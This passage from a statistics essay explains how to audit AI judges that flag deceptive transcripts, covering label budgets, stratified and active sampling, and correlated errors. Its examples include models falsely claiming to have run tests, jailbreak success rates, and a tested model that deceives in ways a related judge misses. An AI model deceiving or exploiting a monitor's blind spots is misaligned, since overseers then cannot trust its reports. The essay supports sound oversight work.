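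1. Sort the transcripts by the judge's label, and let *r* be the share of a group that people call deceptive. The variance that the judge leaves unexplained within the group is *r*(1 − *r*). In the worked example, *r* is 64% for flagged transcripts and 2.3% for cleared ones, and the average unexplained variance is 0.048. The total variance is 0.09, so the judge leaves 54% of it unexplained.
2. Either *r* or 1 − *r* is at least one half, so *r*(1 − *r*) is at least half of the smaller one. The smaller one is the error rate from giving everyone in the group its more common human label. The unexplained variance is therefore at least half of the lowest error rate possible with these two groups.
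3. There are only four ways to label two groups: keep the judge's labels, swap them, flag everything or clear everything. Clearing everything produces an error rate of θ. If the judge's own error rate is at least θ, and the judge is right at least half the time, none of the four can do better than θ. The unexplained variance is then at least θ/2.
4. The total variance is θ(1 − θ), which is less than θ. The judge therefore leaves more than half of it unexplained, and ρ² is below one half.

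A more accurate judge can save more human labels. If the ratio of the judge's errors to the tested model's deceptive transcripts is ε, and ε is below 1, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of 2 to 2/ε. A tenfold saving at a base rate of 1% would require a judge that is wrong on at most about 0.2% of transcripts. The team would need a very large audit to establish that a judge is accurate enough to need almost no auditing.

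Real judges often fall well below this limit. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to judge six other models, or in some cases themselves. The best possible saving in human labels stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark with expert votes, the saving with GPT-4 as the judge came close to 2 for some of the six tested models but never exceeded it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answers increased the saving on MMLU. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate, but stayed below 2 for the stronger models.

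The saving can be much smaller when the judge and the tested model share strengths. If the tested model correctly answers every yes-or-no question that the judge does, plus some others, the factor can't exceed 1.125, so the judge adds almost nothing. This is also the situation in which the judge's raw scores reverse the ranking.

Dorner and colleagues allow for several exceptions. Judging may be much easier than the task itself, or there may be enough data to train a specialised judge. Deception might be easier to judge if the transcript includes a log of what the model did, because the log would expose a false claim to have run the tests. Sampling some groups of transcripts more heavily can also help. But when Dorner and colleagues checked 57 MMLU subjects, the number of human labels needed fell by more than half in only 6 subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in only 1 when Llama 3.1 405B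 did.

Newer models haven't removed the problem. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The largest reduction was by a factor of 1.45, with GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but the corrected estimate needed four times as many human labels as a plain random sample. These results use a Rogan–Gladen-type correction. PPI++ would mostly have avoided the losses, but it wouldn't have made the judge informative.

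### Budgets for rare behaviour

With the worked example's error rates, the factor-of-two limit applies when fewer than about 5.9% of transcripts are deceptive. The actual saving shrinks quickly as the rate drops further. The table uses a margin equal to half the base rate, because a margin of 2 points would not be very informative for a rate of 1%.

| Base rate | Judge's error rate | ρ² | Saving factor | Human labels alone | With unlimited judge labels |
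|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 6.5% | 0.46 | 1.86 | 139 | 75 |
| 5% | 5.75% | 0.33 | 1.50 | 292 | 195 |
| 1% | 5.15% | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1,522 | 1,365 |

Rare behaviour takes more human labels to measure, for two reasons. A random sample contains few cases of it, so the team needs a larger sample to reach the same relative precision. Most of the judge's flags are also false alarms, so using its labels does less to reduce the number of human labels needed.

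A team that wants a precise rate for a rare behaviour should work on reducing the judge's false alarms before trying to catch more cases. At a base rate of 1%, a judge that caught every deceptive transcript but still flagged 5% of honest ones would have a saving factor of only 1.19. Keeping sensitivity at 0.80 and cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the factor to 1.96. Missed cases matter more if the aim is to find every dangerous transcript.

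### When an audit finds no errors

A small audit of a good judge may contain no disagreements at all. If the judge's true error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random labels is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper limit:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, called the rule of three, has a long history in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that medical researchers needed upper limits on the rates of complications that had not yet occurred.

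An audit that finds no errors in 137 labels is still compatible with an error rate of about 2.2%. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 5,000 transcripts as deceptive, all correctly, and human auditors find no errors in 137 of the transcripts it cleared. Up to 2.2% of the 4,950 cleared transcripts, or about 108, could still be deceptive. The judge's reported rate of deception is 1%, but the true rate could be just over 3%.

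Showing that the error rate is below a lower limit takes a much larger audit. It takes 59 labels with no errors to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which covers false accusations by AI-text detectors, gives 2,995 as the number needed for 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the items are independent, so 300 near-copies of one prompt count as far fewer than 300 labels.

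*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) applies the rule to an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark. Language models had checked the benchmark's tasks for inconsistent materials. People re-examined 90 of the tasks without seeing the models' labels, and overturned two of those labels. They found no errors among the 40 sampled tasks that the models had passed, and the paper gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the error rate for that group. According to the paper, this limit doesn't cover the rest of the audit or mistakes by the human reviewers.

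PPI estimates the judge's errors from the audit, so if the audit finds none, the correction software treats the judge as perfect and produces an interval that is too narrow. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition's audit, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them. They leave the estimated bias at zero but add some disagreement between the judge's labels and the human labels for the software to use.

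The same arithmetic limits what a benchmark can show about a model that never misbehaves in testing. If a model causes harm in 1 of 10,000 conversations, 300 tests will find nothing 97% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes it from a model that never causes harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for a fixed scoring rule and a maximum number of independent tests, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm isn't informative evidence of safety. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline responses can raise the rate above that level, but the rate then covers a broader kind of harm.

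### More models and more subgroups

The judge's errors can differ between models, so each model needs its own audit. One audit with a margin of 2 points at a base rate of 10% takes 505 human labels, so auditing ten models takes 5,050.

If the team wants 95% confidence that all ten intervals contain the true rates, it needs still more labels. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% chance of error among the ten models and replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.81. Each model then needs 1,140 labels, for a total of 11,400. Separate 95% intervals are reasonable if readers will look up one model at a time, but a claim about the whole table needs the correction.

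Separate estimates for subgroups require even more human labels. Suppose the 5,000 transcripts of one model are split equally among five languages, and the team wants a margin of 2 points for each. With only 1,000 transcripts per language, fewer are left for the judge alone to label, so the judge reduces the human work less. Each language needs 774 human labels, compared with 865 without a judge, for a total of 3,870. If the team instead divides the original 505 labels equally, each language has a margin of about 4.5 points, which may be enough to notice a serious problem in one language without any extra labels.

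### Comparing two models

Whether a new version is better than the old one often matters more than the published rate. If the two models answered different prompts, the sampling errors in their rates add up. With both rates near 10%, a margin of 2 points on the difference requires 1,106 human labels per model, or 2,212 in all, compared with 505 for a single rate.

Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces the number of human labels needed, because some prompts trigger the measured behavior in both models and others in neither. This multiplies the variance of the difference between the models by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between their outcomes on the same prompt. As Arawjo points out, the team gets this benefit only if people label both models' answers to each audited prompt.

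But pairing can also make the judge less useful. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives how the saving changes. If a judge multiplies the effective sample size for one rate by τ, then for a paired comparison it multiplies it by

$$1 + (\tau - 1)\,\frac{1-r}{1-r_\varepsilon}$$

Here *r*ε is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two answers. The formula assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, that its verdict on one answer doesn't depend on the other, and that the two models' outcomes and the judge's errors vary equally. If both models succeed and fail on the same prompts, the judge has few differences to detect but still makes random errors. Errors that occur on both answers cancel, so correlated errors help in this comparison.

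In the worked example, τ is 1.86. If *r* is 0.5 and the judge's errors are unrelated, τ falls to 1.43. The team then needs human labels for both answers to 638 prompts, or 1,276 labels, compared with 865 prompts without a judge. The judge reduces the labeling by 26%, compared with 42% for a single rate. Pairing is still worthwhile because it cuts the total from 2,212 labels to 1,276.

Li measured the benefit on coding agents, using software tests instead of people as the standard. Across 20 pairs of agent versions on 250 tasks, adding the judge to an audit of 80 tasks narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only 5%, about as much as auditing nine more tasks. Relying on the judge alone was worse. In 8 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge's interval showed an upgrade that the tests could not establish.

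A team can make the interval narrower by choosing the weight on the judge separately for each comparison. Dorner and colleagues note that this has a drawback for leaderboards because the estimates for different pairs may then be inconsistent, with model A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

Some comparisons need more prompts instead of more human labels. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined question-by-question results for five small models on four benchmarks with known answers. In seven comparisons, the models' scores differed by at most 2 points. None of the four statistical methods tested found a significant difference in six of these, and only some did in the seventh. Every answer already had a correct label, so an audit could not have helped. Before it starts, a team should check whether labelling every transcript would be enough to tell the models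 apart. In the worked example, even 5,000 human labels would leave a margin of 0.8 points on one model's rate.

### What the evalstats rules of thumb promise

Arawjo's evalstats package comes with simpler guidance, based on simulations:

- Collect at least 30 human labels for each condition, such as each model in a comparison. The software reports no corrected statistics below 15.
- Aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4. In the simulations, this multiplied the effective sample size by 1.57 on average and by at least 1.36.
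- If ρ² is below 0.2, use only the human labels or improve the judge and test it again on other data. At about 0.2, the average gain was as low as 1.06 in the worst setting.

For yes-or-no labels, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and 0.2 to about 0.43. These thresholds are more useful than the usual names for ranges of kappa because they relate to how much human work the judge saves. But Arawjo cautions that even a judge at the recommended level may not save much work. With 30 human labels and 300 judge scores per condition, such a judge adds the equivalent of about 17 human labels.

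The minimum of 30 is meant to keep the statistical methods reliable, but it doesn't guarantee a useful margin of error. With 30 human labels and 5,000 judge labels, the worked example would have a margin of about 8 percentage points around a rate of 10%. On average, the audit would contain three deceptive transcripts, and about one audit in 24 would contain none. At a base rate of 1%, three audits in four would contain none.

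ρ² also depends on the base rate. With the worked example's error rates, it falls below 0.4 when the base rate drops under about 7%, and below 0.2 at about 2.3%. A judge that passed on one model could therefore fail on a more honest one, even with the same error rates. That result would be correct, because the judge can't save many labels in a random audit of the second model, though it may still be good at finding transcripts for people to read.

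### Stopping early

A team may want to check its results as labels arrive and stop once the estimate looks precise enough. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because each check is another chance to get a misleading result. If a team checks ten times at equal steps and stops as soon as the 95% interval excludes a particular rate, it will exclude that rate about 19% of the time even when it is the true rate. Stopping when the interval reaches a target width is also risky, because for a rare behaviour the interval is narrower when the audit has found fewer cases, so audits that happen to underestimate the rate tend to stop first.

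A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, so the team can check the interval after each label and stop whenever it likes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs one that uses judge labels.

Their method scores each transcript, starting with a prediction of the human label based on the judges' outputs and earlier human labels. If people read the transcript, the method adds the human label minus the prediction, divided by the chance that they would read it. As with PPI, the average of these scores is then correct even if the judges are bad. The method selects more of the transcripts whose human labels seem hard to predict, but every transcript has a minimum chance of selection.

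The interval comes from an imaginary series of bets. For each possible rate, such as 7% or 12%, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the scores' true average is different. If that rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method rules out each rate for which the gambler has reached $20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

Gao and colleagues tested this on three datasets, using three inexpensive judges. They estimated how often another model agreed with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, the average political leaning of news articles in AllSides, and the share of misinformation among headlines in Misinfo. The table shows how many human labels each approach needed for a margin of about 5 points. The last column uses the formula for *n*\*, assuming no judge and a random sample whose size is fixed in advance.

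| Dataset | New method | Best rival that allows early stopping | Fixed-size sample, no judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | 870 | 1,100 | about 360 |
| AllSides | 483 | 566 | at most 385 |
| Misinfo | 616 | 742 | about 380 |

The new method needed 15% to 21% fewer labels than the best competing method, and the savings were usually larger for narrower margins. But because it allows stopping at any time, it needed more human labels, even with three judges, than a fixed-size sample with no judge. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar result for checking image labels, of which 8.09% were wrong. Its best method with a confidence sequence took a median of 1,394 checks to reach a margin of 2 points, whereas a fixed random sample would need about 750.

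If a team only wants to avoid guessing the base rate, it can run a small pilot and then fix the size of the main audit. A confidence sequence is worth the extra labels when the team needs to act on partial results, for example by halting a release as soon as the deception rate is clearly too high.

The guarantee holds even when the judges' errors are correlated. In simulations, Gao and colleagues raised the correlation between three judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. In another test, they made all three judges misread the same 8% of items. In both cases, the intervals kept their stated coverage and the method still needed fewer human labels than competing methods. However, the method requires correct human labels and a mix of items that stays the same throughout the audit, so a team that switches to a new version of the tested model halfway through has to start a new sequence.

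## Choosing which items people read

The margins of error calculated so far apply when people read a random sample of the transcripts. If they choose transcripts another way, 200 labels may give a more precise rate, a badly biased one, or no rate at all.

### Why random sampling is the default

In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection, so the plain average of the human labels is unbiased. The sample also doesn't depend on the judge. If the team later replaces the judge or wants the rate for a single topic, it can use the same labels without adjustment.

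The drawback is that most of the reading is dull. In the worked example, the judge clears 175 of the 200 sampled transcripts, and people agree with it on 171 of those. Auditors may therefore want to skip the cleared transcripts and read only those where something seems wrong.

### Reading only flagged or disputed transcripts

Suppose people read 200 of the 625 transcripts that the judge flagged and call 128 of them deceptive. The team now knows that about 64% of the flags are correct, so at least about 8% of all 5,000 transcripts are deceptive. But it knows nothing about the 4,375 cleared transcripts. The audit would give the same result whether they contain 100 deceptive ones, which would make the true rate 10%, or 1,000, which would make it 28%. The audit can also only lower the measured rate, because people can remove flags but not add them.

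Another shortcut is to run a second judge and read only the transcripts on which the two disagree. The first judge makes 325 errors in the 5,000 transcripts, 225 false alarms and 100 misses. Suppose the second judge also makes 325 errors, and 200 of them (130 false alarms and 70 misses) are the same as the first judge's, which can easily happen when models are trained on similar data. The judges then disagree on 250 transcripts. People who read all 250 will find the first judge wrong on half of them, which makes it look useless. They will find none of the 200 shared errors, so the rate after their corrections will be 11.2% instead of the true 10%.

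Transcripts that two judges label differently are worth reading when the aim is to choose the better judge. If both judges give a transcript the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so only the transcripts they disagree on affect the difference in their accuracy.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The main automatic judge, Llama Guard, counted 39.6% of 720 responses as successful attacks. To check such labels, two of the researchers read 240 responses. They balanced successes against failures and deliberately included many responses on which the automatic judges disagreed. Their final labels were 58 harmful, 74 safe and 108 ambiguous.

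Park and colleagues warn that the proportions in the audit are not estimates of the attacks' success rate, so the 24% harmful share does not show that Llama Guard greatly overstates that rate. The same caution applies to the judges' accuracy. Llama Guard matched people on 102 of the 132 unambiguous responses, or 77%, but a sample with fewer disputed cases would probably give a higher figure. Turning the 240 labels into a rate would require knowing each response's chance of selection.

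The C-SafeQA benchmark also concentrates expert effort on disputed cases, but experts check some of the others too. They inspect 20%, 40% or 80% of the cases in a group, depending on the group. If those cases are chosen at random, an analyst can estimate the total number of errors by counting each error found as 5, 2.5 or 1.25 errors, respectively.

### Sampling flagged and cleared transcripts at different rates

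A stratum is a group of items with its own sampling rate. The judge's verdict is an obvious way to divide transcripts into strata, because the flagged ones are a mix of deceptive and honest, while nearly all the cleared ones are honest. The team therefore usually learns more from reading another flagged transcript than another cleared one.

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels *n* between strata so as to minimise the variance:

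$$n_h = n \times \frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

Here *N*ₕ is the number of items in stratum *h*, and *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of their human labels. For a yes-or-no label, *S*ₕ is the square root of *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share that people would call deceptive. *S*ₕ is 0.48 for the flagged transcripts (64% deceptive) and 0.149 for the cleared ones (2.3%). Multiplying by the stratum sizes, 625 and 4,375, gives 300 and 654, so the flagged transcripts should get 300/954 of the 200 labels, or 63, and the cleared transcripts should get the other 137.

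| Flagged transcripts read | Cleared transcripts read | Margin of error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 175 | ±3.1 points |
| 63 | 137 | ±2.7 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±2.9 points |
| 175 | 25 | ±5.2 points |

In the first row, the team samples both strata in proportion to their size, which is as precise as PPI++ with a simple random sample. With random sampling, the team would need about 266 labels instead of 200 to narrow the margin from ±3.1 to ±2.7 points. Splits close to the best one give nearly the same margin, so a rough guess at the judge's error rates is good enough. But a team that reads mostly flagged transcripts gets a wider margin than the ±4.2 points it would get by ignoring the judge.

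The team must then weight the labels. Suppose people find 40 deceptive transcripts among the 63 flagged ones and 3 among the 137 cleared ones. The plain average is 43 of 200, or 21.5%, which is more than twice the true rate because the sample contains far too many flagged transcripts. Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias by dividing each label by the transcript's chance of selection. A flagged transcript had a chance of 63 in 625, so each one stands for 9.9 transcripts. A cleared one had a chance of 137 in 4,375 and stands for 31.9. The estimated number of deceptive transcripts is

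$$40 \times 9.92 + 3 \times 31.93 \approx 493$$

or 9.9% of the 5,000. The same weights apply to agreement, sensitivity and any other figure from the audit. Here the estimated sensitivity is 397/493, or 0.81, but it depends heavily on the 3 missed cases. With a fourth, it would be 0.76.

Neyman's rule is especially useful for rare behaviour. With strata based on the judge's verdict, the labels for flagged and cleared transcripts should be in the ratio

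$$\sqrt{\text{sensitivity} \times (1 - \text{specificity})} : \sqrt{(1 - \text{sensitivity}) \times \text{specificity}}$$

The base rate cancels out, so for this judge about 31% of the human labels should go to flagged transcripts whether deception is common or rare. With unlimited judge labels, this split reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 2.47 at any base rate. The saving from PPI++ with random sampling almost disappears when the behaviour is rare. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 615 human labels with the best split, compared with 1,365 for PPI++.

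The estimate of missed cases is unreliable, though. Of those 615 labels, 422 would go to cleared transcripts, and only about 1 in 470 of these is deceptive. Around four audits in ten would find no missed cases, and the usual formula would then put the judge's miss rate at zero. By the rule of three, up to 0.7% of the cleared transcripts could still be deceptive in that case, so the team should report that limit alongside the estimate.

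### How much stratified samples save in practice

Kim gives an example with two strata of 500 items each, where the goal is to match the precision of 200 human labels. The squared correlation between judge and human ratings is 0.8 in the first stratum and 0.3 in the second. The best allocation needs 94 labels, with 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. A poor allocation, with 150 in the first and 45 in the second, needs 195.

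The poor allocation puts most of the labels where the judge is reliable. By Kim's formula, sampling both strata at the same rate would take about 101 labels, and the best allocation saves only 7% of them. In her comparisons, the largest saving over uniform sampling was 12.9%, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.1, and the saving was barely 2% with 0.6 and 0.3. The worked example does better because its strata differ more. Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both strata, but in the example the standard deviation of the human labels is more than three times as large for flagged transcripts as for cleared ones.

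*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that combines strata with the corrections described earlier. The weight on the judge's labels can vary between strata, and the method uses the judge's predicted probabilities to decide how many items people should read from each.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much each of these steps adds. They used three datasets of human preferences between answers, plus AttributedQA, in which people judged whether the sources cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. Every item already had a human label, so they could hide the labels, run each method many times and compare its estimates with the true average.

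Most of the benefit came from the simplest step, which was to sort items into ten groups by the judge's score, sample each group in proportion to its size and take a weighted average of the human labels. On the preference data, random sampling without the groups had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. After grouping, even the best possible linear correction would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Grouping and correcting largely use the same information, so a team that has done one gains little from the other. If the judge answers only yes or no and items are grouped by its answer, the correction adds nothing, because every item in a group has the same judge label.

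*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, by Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (European Conference on Information Retrieval, 2026), compares ways to divide items into strata. Three language models graded how relevant documents were to search queries, and the researchers tested which features predicted the models' mistakes. The grade was the best single predictor for every model on every collection, better than the model's probability for that grade. Sampling by grade required 12% to 76% fewer human labels to estimate the average size of the models' errors. Adding the probability raised the largest reduction to about 85%, but the results were less stable.

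Estimating kappa was harder. On two collections, stratifying by grade usually reduced the number of labels needed, by up to about 20%. On the third, it required more labels than random sampling. For the judge Qwen3 30B, using three strata required 1,512 labels, compared with 950 for random sampling, and the average estimate was 0.13 when the true kappa was 0.21. Merlo and colleagues attribute the extra labels to one stratum that held over 85% of the items. A design that works well for estimating an average error can therefore work badly for kappa, so the team should decide which figure it wants before drawing the sample.

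### Reading more of the items the judge is unsure about

A judge that gives a probability of deception provides more detail than a yes-or-no verdict. Active inference, which Zrnic and Candès (2024) proposed in *Active Statistical Inference*, uses it to set a separate chance of selection, π, for each item. The chance is highest when the judge's probability is near 50% and lowest when it is near 0 or 100%. The estimated rate is the average, over all the transcripts, of

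$$f + (Y - f)\,\frac{\xi}{\pi}$$

where *f* is the judge's label, *Y* is the human label, and ξ is 1 if people read the transcript and 0 if they don't. The early-stopping method of Gao and colleagues scores transcripts in a similar way. Each error that people find counts 1/π times, to stand for similar errors that nobody read. If π is the same for every transcript, the method is ordinary PPI.

As with the other corrections, a bad judge doesn't bias the estimate, as long as π is known and never zero. The estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error. In experiments with survey, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès found that active inference could save over 80% of the labels that random sampling without a model would need.

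The method fails when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the judge in the worked example is almost certain about every transcript it clears, including the 100 deceptive ones, so each cleared transcript gets a 0.5% chance of selection. People would then read about 22 cleared transcripts and 178 flagged ones. About 61% of such audits would include none of the 100 deceptive transcripts the judge cleared, and their estimates would be around 8%. In the other audits, each of those transcripts that people read would count as 200 and raise the estimate by 4 points. The estimates would still average 10% over many audits, but the margin of error for one audit would be about ±5.7 points, compared with ±4.2 for a random sample chosen without the judge.

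Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by mixing in uniform sampling, so that no item has a tiny chance of being selected. With an equal mixture in this example, each cleared transcript has a 2.25% chance and counts as 44 if selected. The margin falls to about ±3.0 points. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which updates the chances after every new label, also mixes in uniform sampling.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, instead use data to choose the mixture of uniform and active sampling. They collect some labels to learn where the model makes errors, then pick the mixture that gives the lowest variance, allowing for the possibility that the learned error pattern is wrong. In tests on political bias, politeness and misinformation, active sampling based on GPT-4o's stated confidence often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident. The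 robust version was almost never worse than either uniform or ordinary active sampling.

But uniform sampling is a weak baseline. On AttributedQA, Liu and colleagues found that their version of the robust method was more precise than its uniform counterpart for 18 of the 19 systems, but more precise than the simple stratified average for only 4. Their method also exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs because it controls only the expected number of labels.

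Overconfidence can also distort how a stratified sample divides labels among groups. When Liu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities to decide how many labels each group should get, the mean squared error fell by half for one system and rose by 72% for another. In the second case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top group had good support, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. People found good support for only 77% of those answers.

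A team with no earlier audit of the same judge should therefore start with proportional sampling in a few strata, as Liu and colleagues recommend. If the team has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on similar transcripts, Neyman's rule is a reasonable next step. Active sampling adds complexity, and its benefit depends on how well the judge's confidence predicts its errors.

### Keeping tuning data out of the audit

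If a team uses the audit labels to improve the judge's prompt, the correction will be too small, as explained earlier. According to Arawjo, developers of language-model judges rarely use separate data for aligning the judge with people and for validating it, although machine-learning researchers routinely make such a split for the models they train.

Even choosing between finished prompts can exaggerate how often the judge agrees with people. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 200 transcripts, and each would agree with people on 93.5% of all transcripts. Some will do better on these 200 by luck. If their errors were independent, the best would show about 97% agreement. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real exaggeration would be smaller.

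Choosing the prompt with the least measured bias is worse for the corrected score. The bias measured on 200 transcripts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a prompt with a true bias of 2.5 points can easily appear to have none. If the team picks that prompt because it appears unbiased, PPI will subtract nothing and leave the rate at 12.5%, and the interval won't account for the selection.

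The team should divide the transcripts into a tuning set and an audit sample before anyone labels them. The tuning set doesn't have to be random, because it isn't used in the estimate, so it can include old transcripts, invented ones or an unusually large share of difficult cases. The audit sample must come from the transcripts that the benchmark scores, with a known chance of selecting each one. The team should fix the judge's model version, prompt and flagging threshold before it sees any audit labels.

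If the team then finds a fault during the audit and repairs the judge, the audited transcripts become tuning data. The team can still use their human labels as a random sample to estimate a rate without the judge, but it needs new human labels to correct the repaired judge's score. If it can't get enough new labels, it can split the existing ones in half, tune one version of the judge on each half, correct each version with the other half and average the two results. Each version must also label all the transcripts, which usually costs little.

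Pilot labels need similar care if they determine how many more transcripts people read from each stratum, because they can bias the average. If a stratum's pilot contains no deceptive transcripts, its labels don't vary, so the allocation rule assigns few further labels there and the pilot keeps most of its influence on the average. When Liu and colleagues let a pilot set the allocation and then pooled all the labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Fixing the allocation in advance avoids this bias.

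### Minimum numbers for languages, topics and models

A random sample can leave small groups almost unexamined. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 transcripts are in English and 250 are in each of four other languages. A random sample of 200 would include about 10 in each smaller language. If the judge mislabels a tenth of the transcripts in one of those languages, a sample of 10 has a 65% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance.

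Setting a minimum of 30 labels for each smaller language uses 120 of the 200 labels and leaves 80 for English. Each English label represents 50 transcripts, and the margin of error for the overall rate grows from about ±3.1 to ±4.0 points. Adding 57 English labels would restore the original precision. The minimum lets the team check every language for serious faults, although 30 labels are too few to estimate a precise rate for any one of the smaller languages.

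The same approach works for topics and tested models, but the team shouldn't make a stratum for every combination. Five languages, four topics, ten models and two verdicts give 400 strata, so even two labels per stratum would take 800 labels, and two are too few for a reliable confidence interval. For one AttributedQA system with 100 labels spread unevenly over ten groups, Liu and colleagues found that 95% intervals contained the true value only 85.5% of the time. The team can instead split each model's transcripts by verdict, set a minimum number of labels for each language and for each topic, and merge any strata that would get only a handful of labels.

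For a leaderboard, a sampling plan also has to suit comparisons between models. With 250 labels per system on AttributedQA, dividing the labels according to the judge's probabilities gave more precise scores than proportional sampling for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system in only 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1%. This was partly because people read fewer of the same questions across systems, so less of the chance error cancelled out in the comparisons. The scores of the leading systems also became less precise.

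## Checking whether the judge shares errors with the models it grades

Suppose two models each deceive in 10% of 5,000 transcripts, and the same judge grades both. The judge correctly labels 95% of each model's honest transcripts. But it catches 80% of the first model's deception and only 50% of the second's, because the second model is closely related to the judge and tends to mislead in ways the judge misses. The judge therefore reports a deception rate of 12.5% for the first model and 9.5% for the second.

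The models are equally deceptive, but the 3-point gap looks statistically significant. It is nearly five times its standard error of about 0.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in half a million studies.

Pooling audit labels from the two models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people read 100 transcripts from each model, and the team uses all 200 labels to correct both scores. If the samples have the same proportions as the full sets, the corrections give the following rates.

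| | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True rate | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Judge's raw rate | 12.5% | 9.5% | 3.0 points |
| Plain PPI, pooled audit | 11.5% | 8.5% | 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled audit | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5.0 points |
| PPI++, pooled audit | 10.8% | 9.2% | 1.6 points |
| Any of the three, separate audits | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

In the pooled sample, the judge flags 11% of transcripts as deceptive and people flag 10%, so plain PPI subtracts one percentage point from both models' scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. PPI++ narrows the gap by pulling both scores towards the pooled human rate, but it would shrink a real difference too. Auditing each model separately removes the gap because it lowers the first model's score by 2.5 points and raises the second's by half a point.

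The second model's raw score is the more accurate of the two because the judge's misses (5% of transcripts) nearly cancel its false alarms (4.5%). A team that checked only the bias on that model would think the judge was working well. It would have to check sensitivity to find that the judge misses half of the deception.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two models have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same items more often than expected by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how common this is. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another leaderboard, Helm. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

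Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. On both leaderboards, models from the same company shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

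Random guessing is a weak baseline for comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models can also appear to share an error when both are right and the answer key is wrong. But the overlap still matters for judging. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate Helm model from each provider and used its answers as the key for grading the others. Each of these judges inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Several inflated the scores of weaker models from their own provider most. They also understated the scores of stronger models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it got wrong.

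These judges never read the answers they graded. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to normal judging in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, both as multiple choice and as open questions. Nine judges then marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Their similarity measure resembles kappa, but it subtracts the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

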